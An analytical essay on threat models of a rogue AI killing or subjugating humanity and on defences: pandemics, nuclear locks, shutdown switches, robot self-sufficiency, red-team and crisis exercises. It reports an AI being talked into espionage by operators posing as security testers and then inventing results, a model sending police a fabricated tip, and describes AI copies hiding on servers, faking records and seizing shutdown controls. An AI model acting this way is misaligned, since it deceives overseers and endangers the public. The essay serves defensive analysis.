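Respirators do much less in a nuclear war. They keep radioactive dust out of the lungs, but dust on the ground and on roofs gives off gamma rays that pass through a mask. People need thick walls or earth around them until the radiation fades. As a rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth with each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the level is 100 units after one hour, it is 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. A family that can stay in a basement for two weeks, with water, food and a way to filter the air, avoids most of the dose.

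Hunger could kill far more people. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and in 2022 Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people. The protection against this is stored food. An adult needs about 0.6 kilograms of dry grain a day for energy, so 340 million Americans would need about 75 million tonnes a year. The United States harvests roughly 400 million tonnes of maize in a normal year and uses most of it for animal feed and ethanol. Feeding that maize to people instead could delay famine considerably if trucks and mills still worked, but silos hold much less just before the harvest than just after it, and the cold could last for several years. Countries that import most of their grain would have far less to divert.

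### Would a pandemic finish humanity off?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has one ending in which an AI that already dominates the world kills nearly everybody. It secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, then triggers them all at once. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines.

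In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that a pandemic would be very unlikely to end so neatly. He expects cleaner air to reduce transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, would reduce it by a factor of 3, and medicines that strengthen the immune system in the airways would reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

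That holds only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing that number by 18 gives 0.67 to 1, but dividing it by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading. Buterin offers the three factors as rough guesses, and the trial in the Australian care homes gives reason to doubt that cleaner air alone would achieve a factor of 4 in practice.

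His case against the silent part of the attack is stronger. A dozen unfamiliar organisms would have to infect almost everyone without appearing in any monitored sample, and frequent sequencing in many countries would make that much less likely. He calls an AI's use of biological weapons "extremely dangerous" whatever people do, but thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose. This seems plausible if the AI loses little by waiting, but an AI that expected people to shut it down next week would have much less to lose by attacking.

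Buterin says success depends on the AI not controlling the local authorities that provide physical security, not being able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not dominating public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. Critics reply that an AI this powerful would sabotage the defences long before it attacked. Buterin also assumes that people have very advanced technology of their own, since he is answering a scenario in which AI has cured ageing by 2029. He suggests that the world's second-strongest AI could install the sensors, lamps and filters. People without an AI they trusted would have to install them themselves, and would need to start years earlier.

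### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied the same problem for RAND in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this. Vermeer explains the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and set aside whether it would want to. A catastrophe that left a viable population did not count as extinction.

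Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not contaminate all the farmland. Vermeer expects some people would survive and could rebuild.

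The team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave over 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But he thinks an attack with more than one pathogen could kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to find and attack separately. The team could not say whether such an attack was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

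The climate route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the report as calling the industrial gases a true extinction threat, though the team was unsure what an AI would contribute. Respirators and shelters would be almost useless against permanent heat. But factories would have to make the gases on an enormous scale, which would give people a long time to notice and stop production.

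The team concluded that an AI could succeed by any of these routes only if it aimed to cause human extinction, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded or deceived people into helping it and hiding its actions, and kept running after its human maintainers had died.

Considering each threat separately may overstate the chance of survival. The RAND report notes that a disease would not have to be as lethal if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered. A small population would also be more vulnerable to the next drought or epidemic. The team studied only dangers that people already understand, so we can learn little from its findings about a weapon that nobody has thought of.

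### Alive but not in control

An AI could win without killing everyone. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, makes this its main objection to RAND. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. The comparison leaves out the soldiers who had already died in the invasion and the German threat to bomb other cities, but the general point is sound. An AI that gained control by forcing a surrender could then pursue any further aims without hurry.

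The Dutch got their country back because other countries went on fighting. If an AI controlled the whole world, nobody would be left outside its control to rescue the survivors. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) accepts that defences like Buterin's could prevent a sudden, total victory and that a real conflict would probably be messier than Kokotajlo's scenario. But it argues that a country whose power grid and networks withstood the first attack would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's largest economies.

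Whether survivors could resist depends heavily on who they are and where. If 800,000 people survived at random, there would be one for every 185 square kilometres of land. They might keep the species alive, but they could not run a power grid or an army. *Extinction of the human species* points out that humanity could die out without everyone being killed, if the few survivors could not support themselves or have children. Forty million healthy workers who were still doing their jobs and in contact with one another would be far better able to resist. Respirators would therefore help people resist an AI mainly by keeping organisations working, which is a good reason to give respirators first to people who run power stations and water systems.

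Those workers could also refuse to repair the machines of any AI that still needed them, or cut off its electricity. An AI that knew this would have reason not to start a pandemic until robots could replace them. But as long as the workers kept doing their jobs, protecting them would help the AI too, because the power stations that supply hospitals also supply data centres.

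## Who gains more from weapons, machines and infrastructure?

Every data centre today depends on people to repair its transformers, deliver its diesel and replace its failed parts, and on others to mine the ores and make the chips. A rogue AI without robots would depend on all of these people. But it might take over machines that people built for their own use, and it would need less human help as it controlled more of them.

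### How long could an AI last without people?

AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations. Electricity would fail first, and most of the grid would probably go down within days with nobody to deliver fuel or correct faults. A large data centre typically stores enough diesel to run for one to three days. A few computers with solar panels and batteries might run for years.

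Chips would outlast the grid. Meta reported in 2024 that while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 AI chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every such fault destroyed a chip, the share lost each year would be:

220 × (365 / 54) / 16,384 ≈ 0.09

If 9 per cent of chips fail each year and none are replaced, 39 per cent (0.91^10) will still work after ten years. Chip makers therefore have little leverage over an AI in a crisis that lasts weeks, but electricity workers have a great deal.

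Leverage helps only if people use it. Economic historians estimate that during the Second World War, Germany took at least a third of occupied France's national income in the peak years, although few French people wanted the Germans there. Most workers stayed at their jobs because their families needed wages and coal. An AI that needed its workers alive might still rule them in the same way. It could also do without most of humanity. If it needed 50 million workers, about 0.6 per cent of the people alive, it could release a pathogen and give respirators only to them.

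### How many people would it need?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a threshold in Planned Obsolescence for when this dependence would end. The threshold is a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems and supporting factories, mines and robots that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. The robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the chips and build the power stations. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She accepts that an AI might take over the world before then, while it still relied on people for some physical work.

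In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are limited more by their intelligence or their hardware. Cotra suspects intelligence, which a capable AI could supply itself. Lee argues that robots lack the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control of force, and that they are harder to keep in working order. A person can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. If Lee is right, even a brilliant AI would have to wait for better hardware.

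They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of workers who knew which settings keep a particular machine running would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

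An AI could become much harder to resist without replacing everyone. Cotra suggests that one with millions of robots might need only thousands of people, who could wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thinks tens of millions is more realistic, because the awkward jobs are scattered around the world. If a material comes from one mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. The number matters for resistance because an AI could guard a few thousand workers on one site but would find it much harder to watch tens of millions.

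### Robots in late 2026

Factories have many robots, but few could replace a repair crew. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, in its yearly count, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements, and people bring them parts and repair them.

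Humanoid robots could in principle use tools and buildings made for people, but there are far fewer of them. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) cites IFR's figure of about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 for commercial and professional work, and adds that they often need a human to operate them remotely. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, many did no productive work because research institutions and companies bought them to collect training data.

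Sales have grown quickly since. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth, while factories and warehouses were still running trials. The totals are rough. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, but also a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000.

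Some humanoids do work on production lines. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Figure's robots spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and that Tesla has started to produce its Optimus robot but is keeping this year's units for its own tests. Elon Musk aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, though he warned investors that growth would be slow and that reliability was still a central obstacle. Forecasts in this field deserve caution. Bank of America expected 90,000 humanoids to ship in 2026, which on Counterpoint's count would require about 52,000 in the last quarter.

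Suppose an AI needed 10 million working humanoid robots and manufacturers ship 50,000 in 2026. When the AI would have enough depends on how fast output grows and how long each robot lasts.

| How long each robot lasts | Output doubles every year | Output grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| It never wears out | 2033 | 2041 |
| One year | 2034 | 2047 |
| One week | 2040 | 2062 |

These dates assume that robots can do the work, which today's robots mostly cannot. The table still shows why Lee's point about repairs is important. Robots that last a week instead of a year delay the AI by six years if output doubles annually, and by 15 years if it grows by 30 per cent a year.

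Growth could also speed up. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Cotra adds that a very capable AI might skip humanoids and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The number of robots can't be used to predict when that would happen.

### Could sheer numbers defeat humanity?

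Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity. He considered what would happen if many AI systems cooperated to do this, leaving aside why they would want to.

Karnofsky assumes that it takes 10^30 calculations to train the first AI that can do anything a remote worker can do, and 10^14 calculations per second to run one copy. The computing power that trained it could then run a single copy for

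10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number would keep rising.

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off the computers would make the AI systems' task harder. The systems would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without being shut down. Human allies might rent one in their own names. The AI systems might instead stay on a company's servers and fake the records to appear to be doing their normal work. From there they could recruit more people, develop weapons or get manufacturers to build robots that the AI systems could secretly access.

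Electricity limits how large an AI's secret headquarters could be. Suppose an AI chip performs 10^15 calculations per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. By Karnofsky's figures, it could run ten copies of the AI. A site with 10,000 copies would need 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts, about as much power as 1,200 American homes use. An ally could pass such a site off as an ordinary business. But 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and 42 gigawatts, more than Britain uses on average. Ten thousand copies working tirelessly as programmers and scientists could do enormous damage, but they would not outnumber an army.

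Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger if the AI copies do not have to hide. He expects companies to deploy huge numbers of them because it is profitable, and to let them run cars, robots and perhaps military drones. The copies would still depend on people for repairs, but people would by then depend on them for transport, payments and much of their defence, so switching them off might hurt as much as a general strike. If deployment is slower, he argues, spare computers would still be everywhere, and one escaped AI could multiply on them. He is right about the computers, but the copies would still need robots or people on site to maintain them and to repair equipment such as electrical transformers.

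### The GTG-1002 campaign

An AI can already do a lot with tools that other people made. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it says the Chinese state sponsored. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

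People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators persuaded it to take part by claiming to work for security companies testing defences.

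Anthropic says that the group relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", which security staff use to look for weaknesses in their own networks. These tools scan networks, test databases, crack passwords and analyse programs. They count as non-learning tools because they are mostly fixed programs. The group's own software mainly connected Claude to them and tracked progress.

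This is good but limited evidence that existing tools can multiply an AI's power. Anthropic does not say how much of the success came from the tools and how much from Claude, and its report includes no technical traces that outsiders could use to check the account. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so people had to check what it found. More recent models may rely less on other people's software. The Astra models that AISI tested in 2026 built their own tools when they needed them.

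Defenders can use the same scanners, with the advantage that they can run them from inside with full permission. Anthropic also banned the group's accounts over ten days, which worked because Claude was running on computers that Anthropic could control. That remedy would not exist against a rogue AI.

### Machines turned against their owners

Breaking into a computer matters more when the computer controls heavy machinery. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet and made it lose power on a motorway while a journalist was driving it. The Jeep's maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker who seized a carmaker's update system could reach every car it serves.

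Industrial plants have safety devices that follow fixed rules and shut equipment down when pressure or temperature gets too high. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The owners found out when the attackers made a mistake that shut the plant down. The controllers had a physical key that could block remote changes, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed them. If the key had been set to block changes, an AI working remotely could not have turned it.

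Manual controls also help people recover. In December 2015 hackers took over the control screens of Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that the operators needed to close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. A company that had removed its manual switches, or dismissed the people who knew how to use them, would have needed much longer.

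Older weapons favour whoever is physically present. When Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, it took about 2,300 of the Iraqi army's Humvees, by the Iraqi prime minister's count. Hackers could not have stolen those vehicles remotely, but the army could not disable them remotely either. The world's armed forces have more than 20 million active members, who can drive lorries and fire rifles without a network. An AI with no robots would need human followers to use the same equipment. This advantage largely disappears with networked drones, because anyone who controls their software can operate them from a distance.

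### Locks on nuclear weapons

A single breach might be enough for an AI to win, however strong the other defences are. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an AI that copies itself to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again unless people obey.

Nuclear weapons have fixed locks against unauthorised use. The United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, partly from fear that allied troops might seize the weapons. The lock inside the weapon keeps it from arming until someone enters a code held by people elsewhere, and disables the weapon after a few wrong codes. If a code has six digits and the lock allows five attempts, a guesser has a 1 in 200,000 chance, and intelligence does not improve the odds if the code is random. Other devices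 prevent some weapons from arming until they sense the forces of flight. Crews also work in pairs so that no one can launch alone.

These locks do not establish whether an order to use the weapon is wise. An AI would probably find it easier to deceive the people who hold the codes than to guess the codes. In 1979 American commanders briefly saw signs of a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the warning system. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An AI that could forge such warnings could lead people to launch weapons that it did not control itself.

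Safeguards differ between countries. British submarine crews can launch their missiles without a code from outside, because the navy relies on several people acting together. Codes also create a weakness, because an enemy that cuts off the people who hold them can prevent a launch, including one meant to disable an AI's electronics. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no means of enforcement, but locks that people must open by hand, using codes held by people, would make it easier to keep.

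### Who controls the off switch?

A remote shutdown control works for anyone who can send the right command. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machines worth about $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and the machines ended up in Chechnya. Nobody there could start them because the dealer had locked them remotely. On the day Russia invaded, hackers had used the same kind of control against its owner, the satellite company Viasat. They broke into the network Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of them across Europe. Operators lost their remote connection to 5,800 German wind turbines.

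A rogue AI that seized a shutdown control could cause disruption by switching off hospitals, banks or the data centres of anyone hunting for it. To survive, it could also stop the shutdown command from reaching its own computers.

Centralising control increases the damage an AI can do by seizing it. Suppose 100 data centres share one switch. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of seizing that switch, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100 at once. If each site has its own switch and the AI has a 1 per cent chance of seizing each one, it would seize one on average, and would have almost no chance of seizing all 100 unless they share a flaw. But people would have to act at 100 places instead of one. A government could keep a central command for speed, while giving each site a manual breaker that works without it and giving hospitals a hand-operated bypass in case the command is false.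 Both the breaker and the bypass should need a person on site to operate them.

### Does the law favour the attacker?

Defenders must obey the law while a rogue AI can ignore it, which otto.barten and Martin see as a fundamental disadvantage for defenders. They are writing about defensive AI, whose owners would be liable for its actions. A security company could protect its clients' computers but could rarely enter anyone else's. Police could act only once somebody had broken the law, and only in their own country. An army or an intelligence service could go further, but another state might treat that as an act of war.

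The same rules apply to a technician with bolt cutters. If a human ally legally rents a building for an AI's servers and pays the bills, the authorities may have no grounds to enter until it is too late. Intervening is even harder if the AI's owner wants it to take power or does not believe it is dangerous.

The law also gives defenders advantages, as otto.barten and Martin acknowledge. Defenders have legal access to money and staff, public credibility, and the cooperation of the authorities. Officials with a court order can tell an electricity company to disconnect a building, and the company will usually do it. An AI would have to forge the order or bribe someone, and would risk discovery either way.

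The law may delay defenders more than it stops them. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were breaking into servers running its email software. On 9 April, 38 days later, a court allowed the FBI to delete the programs that gave the hackers access to hundreds of American computers, without first telling the owners. A rogue AI that doubled its number of copies every week would go from one copy to about 43 in that time. Governments could shorten the delay by deciding in advance what evidence a judge needs. But a standing power to enter or disconnect any computer would be worth stealing, and officials could abuse it long before any AI escaped.

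### What decides who benefits

Most of these tools can serve either side. The table groups them by the factor that matters most for each.

| Tool | Deciding factor | People gain more if | A rogue AI gains more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-testing software | Access | Owners test their own systems and repair what they find | It finds a weakness that nobody has repaired |
| Remote shutdown control | Access | Only authorised staff can send the command | It takes over the control centre or blocks the signal |
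| Networked vehicles and drones | Access | Owners can keep intruders out of the update system | It can send its own commands or updates |
| Manual breakers and key switches | Physical presence | Trained crews can reach them | It has robots or human allies on site |
| Rifles, lorries and other unconnected equipment | Physical presence | Robots are scarce and soldiers stay loyal | It has many capable robots or followers |
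| Power stations | Time | Workers cut the supply while the AI still needs them | Its robots can already maintain a separate supply |
| Chip factories | Time | The conflict lasts for many years | It can win before its existing chips wear out |
| Locks on nuclear weapons | Secrecy | The codes stay secret and leaders recognise false warnings | It steals the codes or deceives the people who hold them |
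| Hidden computing sites | Secrecy | They shelter human command posts and clean backups | An ally conceals who is really using them |

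## How are these defences tested?

Manual breakers help people only if crews can reach them and know how to use them, and many companies have never checked. In 2026 SANS, which trains cybersecurity staff, surveyed people who protect and run industrial plants. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that every security chief who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the company's office systems, and 62 per cent expected to run temporarily on manual controls. SANS also asked 696 practitioners, the people who would have to work those controls. Only 15 per cent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 per cent did not know.

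Both groups could be right, since "temporarily" might mean a day. But only 14 per cent of the chiefs said they routinely ran technical tests, so most had little evidence for their confidence. They also said 83 per cent of their rehearsals required office security staff to attend, while only 58 per cent required plant managers and operators.

People can test a defence in several ways, and each leaves something open.

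| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listing assumptions | What has to be true for the tool to work | Whether it is true, and whether the list is complete |
| Component test | Whether one part works under chosen conditions | Whether the parts work together |
| Red-team exercise | How a real organisation copes with skilled attackers | How it would cope with much better ones |
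| Crisis simulation | What decision-makers would want, and where they would disagree | Whether the measures they choose would work |
| Natural experiment, such as a large outage | What happens when a whole system fails | What an opponent would do to make it worse |

### From a list of assumptions to a real attack

Listing a plan's assumptions takes little effort and can rule out a bad idea early. Vermeer cast doubt on nuclear pulses by asking what would have to be true for them to work. The exercise can also reveal unnoticed dependencies. On 5 May 2026 CISA, the American agency that helps protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, launched a planning programme called CI Fortify. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, CISA tells operators to assume that attackers already have some access to their industrial controls, and that telephone, internet and suppliers may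 be unavailable. It also tells them to plan to run safely in that state for "weeks to months", far longer than the 48 hours in the SANS survey. CISA warns that restoring a system may require a licensing server on the network that operators have just disconnected, in which case even a perfect backup could fail to start.

CISA had hostile states in mind, but its assumptions would also fit a rogue AI. Duncan Greatwood, who runs a security company, pointed to a weakness in the plan under those assumptions. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*) that isolation is not enough if the attacker is already inside and the operator has no further controls there.

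Testing components one at a time can miss problems that appear only when they have to work together. Suppose a water company tests its generator, radios and manual valves on different days, and all of them work. If the radio mast gets its power from a building that the generator does not supply, the crews will lose contact in a real blackout. Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at CISA, says in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* that short, isolated tests can make things look as if they work, but "until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know".

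In a more realistic test, CISA's red team broke into a water utility and a government services provider that had both asked for an assessment. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the team used nearly identical methods on both. The utility's security staff caught and isolated the first intrusion, so the testers switched to an "assumed breach", in which they start from inside the network. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the staff intercepted part of that attack too. At the government services provider, staff received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

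The testers eventually gained full control of both networks. Two organisations are too few to show why one team did better, but the exercise revealed a difference that inspecting their equipment might have missed. Unlike AISI's cyber ranges, it also tested how human defenders responded, although the attackers were human too and may have been slower than a capable AI.

### What large outages reveal

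Accidents sometimes test more than anyone would risk testing on purpose. On 4 October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet for about six hours. Facebook had a program to block dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through. Engineers lost many of their internal tools and had to go to the data centres, where the locks and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them down. The company had often rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, but never the network that connected them all.

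The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a similar failure in July 2022. A configuration error cut off more than 12 million customers, many of them for over a day. The network that staff used to manage the routers depended on the one that had failed, and so did many of their phones. Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause.

Both outages are good evidence that responders need separate communications and a practised way into their own buildings, but weak evidence about a fight with an AI, because nothing was trying to prolong them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex, tightly connected systems nobody can foresee all the ways failures will interact. If Perrow is right, even a careful list of assumptions will be incomplete, and some gaps will appear only when the whole system fails.

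### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Few accidents show how a government would decide to use these tools, so RAND simulated the decision in an exercise that Smith and colleagues call Robot Insurgency. It consisted of four two-hour sessions over two months, each of which involved 11 to 14 people and needed no preparation. Seven players were current or former senior American officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

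The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The scenario was set in the near future, with politics and technology much as they were when the exercise was run.

In the first turn, the players received intelligence reports about the deadly cyberattack in Los Angeles and similar attacks around the world, but did not learn who was responsible. They had to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack. Their options included shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states.

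In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that rogue AI agents were responsible and still spreading. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate. The players reconsidered their earlier advice and recommended new measures.

The players' hardest dilemma was how to respond without knowing who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. The players also favoured more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive, because they feared further attacks.

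The players doubted resilience partly because they feared the agents had spread too far. They also thought infrastructure might be so badly compromised that nobody could easily repair it, and wanted backups for finance, food and health care. Players in one session pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone networks, so officials could not rely on the calls needed to organise a response.

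The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether anyone could shut down only those, or how much harm a shutdown would do. They wanted a private channel to China set up beforehand and a plan that answered these questions. Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous machines. Others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

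A discussion exercise cannot test such measures, because the organisers have to decide what happens when the players order one. The scenario also shaped the findings, since officials who hear that hijacked robots are killing people will naturally ask for a way to switch robots off. Smith and colleagues changed some details between sessions, so the four runs were not exact repeats.

In the second turn, the players received confirmation within a week that a rogue AI was responsible, which they might not get in reality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another simulation, in which players had to respond to a possible loss of control at an AI company without knowing whether it had happened. In RAND's later Societal Warfare games, which involved a Chinese influence campaign instead of a rogue AI, players in seven sessions struggled to identify who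 was responsible in time to act.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the exercise again with extra capabilities, such as rapid attribution. This could show which capabilities officials would use, though the designers would still have to decide how well each one performs.

### Who would sound the alarm?

In a July 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies had not agreed on how to escalate a warning, and experts disagreed about which capabilities were dangerous and which signs to watch for. Detection relied mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model might behave differently when tested.

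Somani and colleagues consider ordinary cybersecurity essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone notices. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They also recommend that developers set clear escalation rules and test them in regular exercises.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies want companies to hold drills and to expect agents to find mistakes in their controls. After an incident, the agencies want companies to check that monitoring, network limits and shutdown controls all work before restarting. Companies should also check that the repaired controls would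 have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

Replaying an agent's recorded actions is a good way to test whether a company has closed the route the agent used, but it cannot show what the agent would have tried next. Running the agent again may not show this either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May considered AI incidents hard to reproduce, because a model can act differently under similar conditions.

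The practices mainly address AI developers and give much less guidance to outside companies whose computers an agent attacks. CI Fortify provides some of that guidance. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*, CISA's acting director said on 13 October that the agency would soon offer infrastructure operators a discussion exercise, but he gave no launch date.

The US Army held an exercise with 14 senior cybersecurity executives on 27 April 2026. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a scenario in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. The participants looked for AI tools to counter the attack, so the exercise provides little evidence of how the Army would manage without an AI it trusted.

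China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. A Chinese standards committee followed in September 2025 with a guide to emergencies in generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Only practising the response can show whether those a plan makes responsible would act in time.

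### What to measure

In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*, CISA's acting director says that defenders must detect intruders quickly, evict them decisively and keep critical operations running. These aims suggest testing defences against a rogue AI by measuring how long people take to detect it, how long they take to contain it, what share of its copies they remove and how much harm it does to people.

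Time to detect is how long it takes somebody to recognise an incident after it starts. In the SANS survey, defenders detected 41 per cent of industrial incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. Detection can take much longer when an AI causes the incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, recounts how an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days. Such figures leave out undiscovered incidents, so the true average is probably worse. Red-team exercises avoid this problem because the testers know when they broke in.

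Time to contain runs from detection until the AI can no longer spread or act. Evaluators can easily stop timing too early. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA's testers took over the water utility's network even though its staff isolated some machines within minutes. An AI agent may also have access to several connected services, so it might still be able to act through them after staff unplug one computer.

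The share of copies removed is harder to measure, because responders don't know how many copies exist. If they delete 990 copies, they have removed 99 per cent of 1,000 but less than 10 per cent of 10,000, and the list of deleted copies looks the same in both cases. The organisers of an exercise can count the copies they planted, but nobody has that count in a real outbreak, where overestimating the share removed could lead people to reconnect their networks too soon.

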